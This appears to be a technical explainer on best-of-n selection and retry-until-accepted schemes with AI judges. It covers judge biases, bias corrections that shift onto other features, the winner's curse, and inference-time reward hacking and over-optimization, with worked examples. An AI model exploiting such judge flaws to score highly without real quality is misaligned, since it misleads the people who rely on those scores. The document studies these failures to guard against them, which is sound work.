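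On the general instructions, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length across all prompts, the measure it targets, from 0.32 to 0.04. But within prompts, where selection takes place, the average size rose from 0.103 to 0.116. Three Skywork models that had favored longer answers favored shorter ones after calibration. The probe reduced the average within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04 on the instructions and from 0.076 to 0.007 on the math problems.

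The probe helped most with DeBERTa, which had the strongest preference for longer answers on both sets of prompts. Either correction made selection worse with the AllenAI model, which already leaned slightly toward short answers. These results support correcting a judge only when its own within-prompt data show a problem. But researchers who helped develop the probe ran the comparison, and they used a default calibration strength instead of tuning it for each model.

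Fein and colleagues also built probes for other biases, and the results depended on how strongly they removed the directions the probes found. An unbiased reward model should prefer a statement of high confidence on correct answers and low confidence on wrong ones. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing them at half strength did not harm the Llama model. They found no direction for agreement with the user that they could remove without side effects. Any removal that made the model less likely to endorse a user's wrong suggestion also made it less likely to endorse a right one.

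Replacing an old reward model may reduce bias more than editing it. In tests by Zhou, Huang and colleagues, an earlier Skywork reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B lost 20.6% of its correct verdicts to misleading features. Its successor, built on the same Llama version with more and better-filtered preference data, lost 11.4%.

### A judge from another model family

If a judge favors its own wording, switching to a judge from another model family should remove that advantage without adding calls. The switch matters most when several models write the candidates.

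Switching to a different judge can also help when a model underrates its own answers. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge one another's answers to 500 difficult prompts and compared each model's rating of itself with the other judges' ratings. Self-ratings ranged from 38% lower than the other judges' ratings, for GPT-4o, to 90% higher, for GLM-4-Flash. A judge from a different vendor can still be biased, since reward models built on Llama and DeBERTa also favor Qwen-like text.

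Vaugrante and Hagendorff's data may show a judge favoring answers from its own model family. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all the answers, and nearly all of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors as a judge were acceptances of wrong answers. On questions where at least 90% but not all of the judge set-ups agreed, GPT-5.5's errors were all rejections of correct answers. Because the study used only one generator, Gemini 3.7 Flash could equally be lenient toward answers from any model. The leniency is a problem for a system that accepts or rejects single answers, whatever its cause.

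### Panels of judges

A panel averages the scores of several judges. This partly cancels biases in opposite directions but leaves any bias that all the judges share. The cost grows with the number of judges, although a panel can use cheaper models.

In the same study of judge design, Vaugrante and Hagendorff formed every possible group of three judges that used different models and measured how far each group's average rating was from the human average.

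| How the three judges differ | Reduction in bias: sentiment | Reduction in bias: toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Different models; prompt and scale free to vary | 37.0% | 34.6% |
| Different models; same prompt and scale | 27.9% | 18.6% |

Using one model with three different rating scales also seemed to improve results on toxicity by 25.2%, but the improvement dropped to 4.6% once the researchers excluded a scale from −3 to 3 that gave unusually poor results. Adding a second judge produced the largest improvement, and judges beyond the third added little.

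The absolute change is smaller than the percentages suggest. On a scale from 1 to 7, a single judge was off by an average of 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity, so a panel removed a few hundredths of a point. The measured bias is also an average offset, which affects whether a candidate reaches a passing score but not which candidate wins best-of-n. The study used ratings of single sentences and did not test whether a panel picks better candidates.

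Zhang, Wang and colleagues went beyond simple averaging and trained a small network to adjust each judge's ratings toward the panel's consensus. On 100 new prompts, the judges' average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. Those rankings compared whole models, which is a different task from choosing among drafts. The researchers also warn that if most of the judges share a bias, such as favoring long answers, their consensus may reinforce it.

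### When one bias replaces another

Most of these corrections target one feature at a time. Lamparth and colleagues describe how this can fail through *reward bias substitution*, in which a correction weakens a reward's dependence on one unwanted feature, but optimization then favors another, and true quality stays the same or falls. They classify corrections by their effect on the optimized outputs.

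| True quality | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Success with a side effect |
| Unchanged | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The outcome can also depend on the data used to fit the correction. The same system can fall in different cells depending on whether the length slope was fitted to human preferences or a model's.

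Suppose we extend the worked model so that the judge adds 0.5 points per standard deviation of length and 0.5 per standard deviation of confident tone. The sixteen candidates are nearly equal in quality, and the correction removes exactly the length bonus. One generator's hedged drafts are longer, so length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5. Another generator's confident drafts are longer, and the correlation is +0.5.

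| Generator | Length shift before → after | Confidence shift before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged drafts are longer | +0.39 → −0.39 | +0.39 → +0.78 |
| Confident drafts are longer | +0.99 → +0.39 | +0.99 → +0.78 |

With the first generator, the length bonus had been helping hedged answers get selected. Removing it doubles the shift toward confidence and makes the selected answers shorter than average. With the second generator, making the same correction to the judge reduces the shifts in both confidence and length. The quality gain stays between 0.05 and 0.06 in every case.

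You can't tell from the judge's scores on a fixed set of test answers which of these will happen, because that depends on the drafts the generator writes. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this for models trained against a reward. They keep the test set, the reward model, the correction and the definition of true quality fixed, and construct four starting models. Every measure computed on the test set is identical in all four cases, even if it uses perfect labels of true quality. But after training, the correction succeeds for one starting model, succeeds with a side effect for another, and results in substitution for a third and overcorrection for the last. Adding more features or harder answers to the test set doesn't solve the problem.

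The researchers also prove that measuring the optimized outputs can show whether a correction removed a bias or shifted it onto another feature. It is enough to compare the averages of true quality and of each unwanted feature before and after the correction. This only rules out shifts onto features that someone measured. Of the 30 published corrections the researchers surveyed, none was reported in enough detail to show that it had removed a bias without shifting another.

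In their best-of-64 tests on the general instructions, selection got worse for two reward models with the calibration and for one with the probe. These tests also can't show whether the failures were overcorrection or substitution, because the researchers did not track confidence, formatting or agreement with the user among the selected answers.

### A length penalty in training

The direct evidence of substitution comes from training, which changes the generator itself. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning against a Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times and averaged the results.

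| Measure | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (written answers) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and got more factual questions wrong. Its confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a correct answer carried higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Training without the penalty had left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy close to their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes. How often the model gave in when a user questioned its answer did not change significantly.

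The researchers attribute the shift to reward models, which give hedged answers lower scores, and to the length penalty, which discourages hedging further. They did not directly test whether the reward for confidence caused the shift. Accuracy also fell much more than confidence rose, and the size of the drop is uncertain, with an interval of 29% to 52% for accuracy at the strongest penalty. The experiment used one generator, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

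In best-of-n, a correction can only change which existing draft wins, so it cannot train the generator to stop hedging. But correcting for one feature can also select for another if the two occur together in the drafts. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty applied to such responses would tend to favor those that endorse the behavior.

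### Rerun selection after every correction

A team can check for substitution with the pilot's logged candidates and labels, usually without generating anything new.

1. Select from the same candidates with the original judge and with the corrected one, keeping n, the selection rule and the tie-break the same.
2. Compare the average true quality of the two sets of winners, along with length, formatting, hedging, agreement with the user and, if several models write candidates, the share each one wins. Resample whole prompts to get an interval for each difference.
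3. If quality falls, try subtracting a quarter, a half and three quarters of the correction. If one of these beats the original judge, the full correction was too strong. If none does, it probably removed something that was informative about quality. Choose the strength on one half of the prompts and confirm it on the other.
4. Repeat the comparison for each generator the system uses, and again when a generator changes.

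A correction can also change the level and spread of the scores, so a passing mark or the λ in soft best-of-n will need to be reset. If quality hasn't improved and the correction has changed an untargeted feature, the original judge is the better choice unless users mind its fault more than the new one.

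## Setting the number of candidates

Even a corrected judge makes mistakes. Drawing more candidates raises coverage, but also increases the chance that one of them scores far above its true quality. The best n therefore depends on how good the judge's highest-scoring answers really are, which a team can measure in its own pilot.

### The winner's curse

When several companies bid for an asset of uncertain value, the highest bidder has usually overestimated it and tends to overpay. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies this *winner's curse* to best-of-n. A candidate can get the top score because it is good, because random noise in the judge's scores favored it, or because it has a feature the judge overrates. Usually more than one of these is true, so the top score overstates quality on average.

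If quality and error both follow bell curves, a formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the size of the effect:

expected overstatement = (1 − h) · e_n · sd(S)

The share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality is h. As before, e_n and sd(S) are the expected maximum and the standard deviation of the scores. In the earlier worked model with varied candidates, h is 44%. The winner of four draws scores 1.54 points above the average candidate but is only 0.69 points better in true quality. The winner of sixteen scores 2.65 points above average and is 1.18 points better.

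The overstatement grows with n, but in this model so does the quality of the answer. An inflated score doesn't by itself make the choice worse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes the same point about randomized experiments, where the loss from a choice depends only on which option someone picks, not on its estimate. The inflated score does harm when a team uses it as a measurement, for example by reporting the winners' average score as proof of improvement. *Over-optimization* is a more serious problem, because true quality then falls while the judge's score keeps rising.

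### Turning score percentiles into true quality

Suppose someone ranked every reply the generator might write to one message by the judge's score. A reply's percentile u, from 0 to 1, is the share of replies that score below it. The winner of n independent draws has a percentile below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability u^n. The winner's percentile therefore has density n·u^(n−1). If Q(u) is the average true quality of replies at percentile u, the expected quality of the returned reply is

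V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Whether or Where?* to show how much the top of the scale matters. At n = 64, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1% of replies.

As an example, suppose true quality equals the percentile u up to u = 0.9 and then falls linearly to 0.7 at u = 1. The judge then ranks nine-tenths of the replies perfectly but overrates the rest.

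| n | Winner's average percentile | Expected true quality | Bound on divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 3.17 |

In this example, quality peaks at n = 10. According to Gui and colleagues, the value of one more candidate depends mostly on how Q(u) changes near u = 1 − 1/n. At n = 10, that is the 90th percentile, where quality starts to fall.

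The last column shows how far selection can move the returned answers from the generator's usual output, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are the same. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the upper bound for best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. This bound is the same for good and bad judges, so it doesn't show whether the change is an improvement. It can also be far too high when the generator repeats itself. A tighter bound in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses the probability of the winning answer. If half the drafts are the same short reply and the judge always prefers it, the divergence stays below log 2, or 0.69, however large n is.

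### How many peaks the curve can have

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, V(n) either moves in one direction only or has a single turning point. It can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily. The theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows steady improvement. It assumes that true quality is bounded and never negative, and that raising n shifts the winner toward higher percentiles in a regular way. This means that the ratio of the density for a larger n to that for a smaller n must rise with u, as must the derivative of the log density with respect to n, which must also be continuous. Best-of-n meets these conditions, since that derivative is 1/n + ln u.

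The theorem is too broad as stated, because it covers any bounded curve Q(u). In the earlier score bands, 20% of low-scoring replies, 76% of middle ones and 40% of high ones were correct. If the top 0.1% of all replies are 90% correct, accuracy is 62% with four draws, falls to 42% with forty, and rises again to 72% with a thousand. Gui and colleagues prove the weaker result that V(n) never has more turning points than Q(u), which allows for this case. If quality rises with the score and then falls once, V(n) has at most one peak, so a team can stop adding candidates at the first decline.

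To find the peak, Khalaf and colleagues propose a procedure called HedgeTune.

1. Collect candidates with both a judge's score and a true-quality label.
2. Convert the judge's scores to percentiles.
3. Find the n at which the slope of V(n) is zero by solving ∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + n·ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0, and round it to a whole number.

In the worked example, the solution is about 10.3, which rounds to 10. A slope of zero can also mark a low point, so it's worth plotting the whole curve before using the answer. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting the labels from a stronger, more expensive judge, though the two judges may share a bias.

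### When true quality falls in practice

Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the first systematic study of over-optimization, *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, in 2023. They treated one fixed reward model as the ground truth and trained other reward models on preference labels it generated.

Khalaf and colleagues used the same design. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and scores from AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, served as the "true" quality. The judges were Pythia models with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 of AlpacaRM's preferences, with a quarter of the labels corrupted in some runs. In some runs, true quality rose and then fell as n increased, and tuning n found the peak. In others, the judge consistently disagreed with AlpacaRM, and the best choice was not to select.

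In a separate test, the relation between score and quality was deliberately reversed for only the top-scoring 5% of 60,000 answers. With about 50 or more candidates, tuned soft selection then gave 10% higher expected quality than ordinary best-of-n.

These experiments confirm that tuning can find a peak when there is one. They are poor evidence of how often a peak occurs with current judges, because the judges tested were tiny, many of their training labels were wrong, and the ground truth came from a model.

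Tests with newer models give mixed results. Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each question in two sets of math problems and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, no curve declined by a statistically reliable amount. In public data covering 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt, failures at the top of the scale were rare and all occurred in code generation. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* tested two model judges on open-ended questions, and the average gain over a single answer grew from 7.8 points with 4 candidates to 17.2 with 40. A larger model from the same family as one of the judges graded the results, so shared preferences may have inflated the gain.

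But on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) reports that accuracy peaked early and fell as n increased to 48, while the reward kept rising. The generator was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the judge was a second-generation Skywork reward model of the same size. Selection can therefore still over-optimize newer reward models at values of n that developers use.

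One cause appears in several of the theoretical papers: the judge's scores for wrong answers are more spread out than its scores for correct ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Going from one draft to two improves accuracy exactly when a correct answer beats a wrong one more than half the time. With many drafts, the group whose scores reach higher wins. If both groups follow bell curves, with averages μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w, the top wrong score catches up with the top correct one at roughly

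n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

This applies when correct replies have the higher average score and wrong ones the larger spread. Suppose correct replies average 7 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong replies average 6 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The crossover is then at about 7 candidates. If the wrong replies' standard deviation is 1.2 instead, the crossover is above 250,000. The judge's accuracy on pairs of one correct and one wrong reply is similar in the two cases, at 71% and 74%, so pair accuracy is a poor guide to how many candidates can safely be used.

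Simulations by Gui and colleagues show the same pattern. When the judge's errors followed a bell curve with the same spread for good and bad answers, quality kept rising up to 512 candidates, the largest number tested. When the errors had much heavier tails, quality fell back toward that of a random draft. When the errors were largest for bad answers, selection could do worse than choosing at random, and in one case it did so even though the judge ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

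Yano and colleagues also propose a rule for stopping early without labels. It fits two bell curves to the scores, assumes that the higher-scoring group is correct, and computes n* from the fit. The rule would fail in the headset example, where the false promises are the higher-scoring group. If the candidates that the judge scores highest may be wrong, the team needs labels to find out.

### Is best-of-n a sound method?

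Two theoretical papers reach opposite conclusions, although Adam Block is an author of both. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the length calibration, measure the expected quality of the returned answer. Let ε be the typical size of the judge's error on ordinary drafts (the root mean square). C measures how far the generator is from an ideal one, with 1 meaning no difference. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of the ideal by at most

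C/n + √n · ε

The first term falls as n grows, because good answers become easier to find. The second rises, because selection reaches answers that the judge scores less reliably. With C = 1 and ε = 0.001, the two terms balance at n = 100, and the shortfall is on the order of 0.01. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case no choice of n does better, while another method can reduce the shortfall to about 0.001.

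That method, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each candidate a weight of max(0, (score − cutoff)/β) and sets the cutoff so that the weights average 1. It then picks a candidate roughly in proportion to its weight. With the headset scores of 7, 9, 8 and 4 and β = 2, the cutoff is 5.33. The customer gets B about 46% of the time, C 33%, A 21% and D never. For a fixed β, the guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows.

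The method's advantage was smaller in experiments. Huang and colleagues generated 20,000 answers per prompt and resampled them. On grade-school math with 8,192 candidates from Phi-3-Mini, best-of-n using a weak reward model did 5.6% worse than a single draft, while their method did 0.9% better. With the two largest reward models, best-of-n gained 12.1% and 13.1%, slightly more than their method's 12.0% and 12.4%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also tuned β but left n at 8,192, whereas a sensible team would reduce n after seeing quality fall.

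Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, instead measure win rate, which is how often the returned answer beats an ordinary draft, with ties counting half. They measure the judge's error as how often it compares two drafts incorrectly. Under these definitions, they prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and that InferenceTimePessimism can do much worse. They argue that win rate suits reward models because people train them on comparisons, without true numerical scores.

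The papers disagree mostly about whether to judge results by win rate or expected quality. A narrow loss and a disastrous one lower the win rate equally. That may be acceptable for a writing assistant, but a shop that has to honor a false promise of a refund loses more from that reply than from a curt one. Expected quality captures this difference. When answers are labeled only as correct or wrong, the two measures agree, and both papers find a well-tuned best-of-n close to optimal. The papers also agree that too large an n can make the answers worse, so choosing n still requires data.

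### Softer selection and better judges

Sriraman and Block propose drawing N candidates and picking one at random from the top N/M, which allows a large pool without always returning the top-scoring candidate. The fraction 1/M determines how strict the selection is, so enlarging the pool no longer makes it stricter. The comparison below applies this and other rules to the worked example, where quality falls above the 90th percentile.

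| Rule | Candidates drawn | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 64 | 0.73 |
| Soft best-of-n, λ = 12 on percentiles | 64 | 0.79 |
| Random choice from the top 13 | 64 | 0.82 |
| Highest score | 10 | 0.80 |

Softer selection recovers most of what best-of-64 loses, but drawing only ten candidates does nearly as well with less than a sixth of the computation. Softer selection is worthwhile if the system has already drawn a large pool, for instance to take a vote, but it is seldom a reason to draw one.

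HedgeTune can also set λ. At the best value, true quality and score percentile are uncorrelated among the selected answers, so stricter selection no longer improves quality. If they are negatively correlated at every λ, the best setting is 0, which means choosing at random. But one setting may not suit every goal. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested several degrees of softness with 75 candidate robot actions. No single setting gave both the most safe task completions and the fewest safety violations under every type of judge error, and the paper calls the remedy modest.

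The best n and the best softness both depend on the judge. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) replace the language model with a regression model simple enough to solve exactly. The generator proposes numbers, and the judge gives higher scores to numbers closer to its own target, which differs from the true target. Error falls with every added sample if the two targets are close together, but if they are far apart, it falls and then rises, so there is a best number of samples. For a fixed number of samples, there is also a best softness, and selection should be stricter when the judge is better.

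The conference slides by Halder and Pehlevan give a more general condition. If higher-scoring answers tend to have lower error, selection helps, at least when it is gentle. Strict selection becomes risky if bad answers also tend to have scores far from the average, which is again the problem of widely spread scores for wrong answers.

Halder and Pehlevan checked the predictions on grade-school math, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the generator and Mistral-7B as the judge. Replacing the judge's simple prompt with a detailed one made stricter selection best, as the theory predicts, but hardly changed the best number of samples. They describe the agreement as qualitative, and the comparison used one set of generated answers.

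Even with a nearly perfect judge, adding samples brings diminishing returns. With a strong reward model that checks each step, the fitted curves imply that doubling the number of samples removes about 12% of the remaining avoidable error for Llama-3-8B and about 4% for a small DeepSeek reasoning model.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

A judge is most likely to be wrong about answers unlike those it learned from, and a large pool contains more of them. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of such answers directly. They train a small network to predict one of the reward model's internal layers, using ordinary answers from the generator. The network predicts well for familiar answers and badly for strange ones, so its error can serve as a warning:

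adjusted score = score − λ · (prediction error)²

This λ sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the λ of soft selection. Training requires prompts but no quality labels. At run time, the penalty requires extra passes through the networks, which take about as much computation as scoring the answer.

The tests used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator and OASST, the weak reward model from the experiments by Huang and colleagues, as the judge. Each cell gives accuracy at the best n, then at n = 512.

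| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

Yu and colleagues trained the penalty only on GSM8K, the grade-school problems, but it also reduced the decline on the two harder sets. The penalty worked better there without the reward model, which suggests that the reward model was making selection worse and that the first remedy should be a better judge. Part of the gain may come from format. In one of their examples, the penalty favors a concise answer that ends in the required form over a long, wrong one that doesn't.

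A more accurate prediction network did not improve selection. Larger networks predicted the reward model's layer more closely, but they did so even for strange answers, so prediction error became a weaker warning of those answers.

On hard problems, however, a penalty on unusual answers could remove the rare correct ones that make a large n worthwhile. The penalty is best suited to tasks where a good answer looks ordinary, such as a reply about a shop's returns policy.

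### A procedure for choosing n

A team can find a suitable n by drawing one large pool for each pilot prompt.

1. **Draw the pool.** Generate as many candidates per prompt as the system could ever afford to use, say 16. Score them all with the production judge and label their true quality. With 200 prompts this takes 3,200 labels, but the team can save some. For n = 4, the lower-scoring half of a pool of 16 produces the winner less than 4% of the time, so the team can label a random quarter of that half and count each label four times. For n = 2 the share is 23%, so the left end of the curve will then be less precise.

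2. **Plot true quality against n.** Use the formula from the bias plots, C(r − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), with each candidate's true quality in place of its word count. For the four headset replies, ranked D, A, C, B by the judge, the chance of returning a correct reply is 50% at n = 1, 50% at n = 2, 25% at n = 3 and 0% at n = 4. One prompt proves nothing, so average the curves over all prompts and compute the margin of error as in the audit.

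3. **Look at the top of the ranking.** Gui and colleagues compare the true quality of the highest-scoring candidates with the average for the same prompts. If the top four of 32 are worse than average, a large n is dangerous. They found that this check predicted where a cap on n would help about as well as the judge's accuracy on pairs did. Since their failures were confined to code generation, it's also worth plotting different kinds of prompts separately where there are enough of each.

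4. **Choose the smallest n near the peak.** In the worked example, seven candidates give 0.79 and ten give 0.80, so three more draws gain less than 0.01. The highest point of a noisy curve is itself subject to the winner's curse, because chance helped to make it the highest. Choose n on half of the prompts, measure its quality on the other half, then swap the halves and compare.

5. **Subtract the cost.** *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes the basic trade-off: each further draw adds less quality but still has to be paid for. Put both in the same unit. If generating and judging one more candidate costs as much as 0.01 of quality is worth, the example system should stop at six. The fifth candidate adds 0.022 and the sixth 0.013, but the seventh adds only 0.008.

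If the curve is still rising at the end of the pool, the pool size is the largest n the data can support. A fault in the top 1% of answers has little effect until n approaches 100, so a curve that rises up to n = 16 doesn't show what happens at n = 200. If no n beats a single draft by more than the margin of error, the system should return its first draft without running the judge. This curve, like the bias plots, needs to be redrawn after any change to the generator or the judge.

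## Redrawing until the judge accepts

Best-of-n uses the same number of draws on every prompt, even when the first draft was good. Redrawing only after a rejection usually takes fewer draws, but each redraw gives the judge another chance to accept a wrong answer, so the number of attempts needs a limit as much as n does.

### What each further draw adds

Suppose a draw for one prompt is correct with probability p. The judge accepts a correct answer with probability t, the *true acceptance rate*, and a wrong one with probability f, the *false acceptance rate*. A single draw is then both correct and accepted with probability a, and accepted at all with probability s:

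a = p·t

s = p·t + (1 − p)·f

The system reaches attempt k only if the judge has rejected the k − 1 answers before it, which happens with probability (1 − s)^(k − 1). That attempt then returns a correct answer with probability a. Adding up the first N attempts gives

P(success) = a·[1 + (1 − s) + … + (1 − s)^(N − 1)] = (a/s)·(1 − (1 − s)^N)

Iyengar proves the same formula for a system that draws all N answers at once and picks at random among the accepted ones. The second factor is the chance that the judge accepts at least one answer, and a/s is the judge's acceptance precision. More draws bring the second factor closer to 1 but leave a/s unchanged, so the formula's value cannot exceed a/s.

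Suppose the support assistant gets a difficult message right in 30% of its drafts, and the judge has t = 0.9 and f = 0.2. Then a = 0.27 and s = 0.41.

| Attempts allowed | Correct reply | Wrong reply | Nothing accepted | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 14% | 59% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 43% | 22% | 35% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 52% | 27% | 21% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 61% | 32% | 7% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 66% | 34% | 0.5% | 2.4 |
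| No limit | 66% | 34% | 0% | 2.4 |

With more attempts, the judge accepts more replies, at a constant ratio of about one wrong reply to two correct ones. After five attempts the system is close to its ceiling, and only changing the generator or the judge would raise that ceiling. Halving the false acceptance rate f from 0.2 to 0.1 would raise it from 66% to 79%. Accepting every correct reply, with f unchanged, would raise it only to 68%.

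With one attempt, adding a judge lowers the success rate from 30% to 27%, because the judge rejects some correct replies and the system has nothing to replace them with. Iyengar found a similar drop on SWE-bench Verified, where filtering a single attempt through a model judge lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, analyze how far this kind of redrawing falls short of an ideal system. Rearranging their result gives the most that unlimited redrawing can add to a single draft:

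a/s − p = p·(1 − p)·(t − f)/s

In the example, that is 36 points. The gain depends on the difference between the two acceptance rates. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones adds nothing, however many retries it triggers. If it accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones (f > t), redrawing makes the answers worse.

When f is very small, a modest number of attempts is fairly safe. Iyengar shows that the success rate after N attempts is at most N·f lower than it would be with a judge that has the same t but no false acceptances. For five attempts, this bound on the loss is 5 percentage points when f = 0.01, but it rises to an uninformative 100 points when f = 0.2.

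### Moving the passing mark

If the judge gives scores, the team also has to choose the passing mark. A stricter mark lowers both t and f. Plotting t against f for every possible mark gives the judge's *ROC curve*. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that for one prompt, this curve and the generator's success rate p fully determine how accurate redrawing is and how many draws it takes. Without a cap on draws, accuracy equals acceptance precision, and the average number of draws is 1/s.

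Suppose a stricter mark gives the support judge t = 0.5 and f = 0.05. It now rejects half of the correct replies, but precision rises from 66% to 81% because t/f has risen from 4.5 to 10. The average number of draws goes from 2.4 to 5.4. If the mark keeps rising, precision approaches a limit set by the slope of the ROC curve at its lower left corner, where the judge accepts almost nothing:

highest accuracy = slope·p / (slope·p + 1 − p)

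Best-of-n has the same limit as n grows, because both methods end up returning answers from the very top of the judge's scale.

A stricter mark can make accepted answers less reliable. In the earlier example with three score bands, raising the mark from the bottom of the middle band to the bottom of the high band lowers precision from 70% to 40% and raises the average number of draws from 1.7 to 10. The proof that accuracy rises with strictness requires a *concave* ROC curve, one whose slope never increases from left to right, and a judge that systematically overrates certain wrong answers doesn't have one.

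Dorner and colleagues also prove that results with few draws are almost useless for predicting results with many. Early gains depend on how the judge treats the weakest answers, while later gains depend on how it treats the strongest. Two judges can therefore perform identically over the first few draws and then diverge, so testing a limit of two attempts does not show how a judge will perform with a limit of ten. On the GSM8K grade-school problems, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, judges built on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B performed the same with few draws and differed only with more.

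For a concave curve, redrawing is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of draws. In the running example, best-of-2 with random tie-breaks returns a correct reply 45% of the time. Redrawing with a limit of three attempts averages 1.9 draws and returns a correct reply 52% of the time. It saves draws on prompts where the judge accepts the first draft.

The experiments supported this. For a small set of GSM8K questions, the researchers sampled and scored 1,000 answers each, and the formulas predicted accuracy closely. On the full GSM8K and MATH-500 sets, redrawing did better than best-of-n at equal computation, though the gap narrowed as computation grew. The proofs cover one prompt at a time, so the evidence for whole data sets comes from these two comparisons. Iyengar's results on CodeContests also show that redrawing can use less computation. Stopping at the first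 accepted program matched the success of drawing the full planned number while using 5% to 25% less computation.

Redrawing is slower than best-of-n, however, because each attempt has to wait for the verdict on the previous one, while a system can write all the best-of-n candidates at the same time. A customer in a live chat may notice the delay when a system writes three drafts in a row.

### Why the limit depends on difficulty

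For a single prompt, the formula implies no limit on retries. Precision is the same on the tenth attempt as on the first, so if one attempt is worth making, the next is too, leaving aside the extra computation. A finite limit makes sense when prompts differ in difficulty, because a rejection is evidence that the prompt is hard.

Suppose half of the shop's messages are easy, with 80% of drafts correct, and half are hard, with 5% correct. The judge has the same t = 0.9 and f = 0.2 on both. It rejects 24% of drafts for easy messages and 76.5% for hard ones, so hard messages make up a growing share of those still waiting for an answer after each redraw.

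| Attempt | Hard messages among those remaining | Chance of acceptance | Acceptance precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 2 | 76% | 36% | 57% |
| 3 | 91% | 28% | 37% |
| 4 | 97% | 25% | 26% |

An accepted reply is probably right on the first attempt but probably wrong by the third, even though the judge and the generator haven't changed.

Whether the next attempt is worthwhile depends on what a wrong answer costs. Let a correct answer earn 1, a wrong one lose c, and abstaining earn nothing. An accepted reply with precision π is worth π − c·(1 − π) on average, which is positive only if

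π > c/(1 + c)

For c = 0.5 the threshold is 33%, for c = 1 it is 50%, and for c = 2 it is 67%. Reading down the last column of the table, the system should make at most three attempts, two, or one. The average value per message confirms it:

| Attempts allowed | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | **0.15** |
| 2 | 0.39 | **0.29** | 0.10 |
| 3 | **0.40** | 0.27 | 0.02 |
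| 4 | 0.39 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.16 | −0.24 |

These figures include the first attempt, so the corresponding retry limits are two, one, and zero. If a correct reply saves the shop $4 of staff time and a wrong one costs it $8 on average, c is 2. The shop should then not retry, and allowing ten attempts would leave it worse off than having no assistant.

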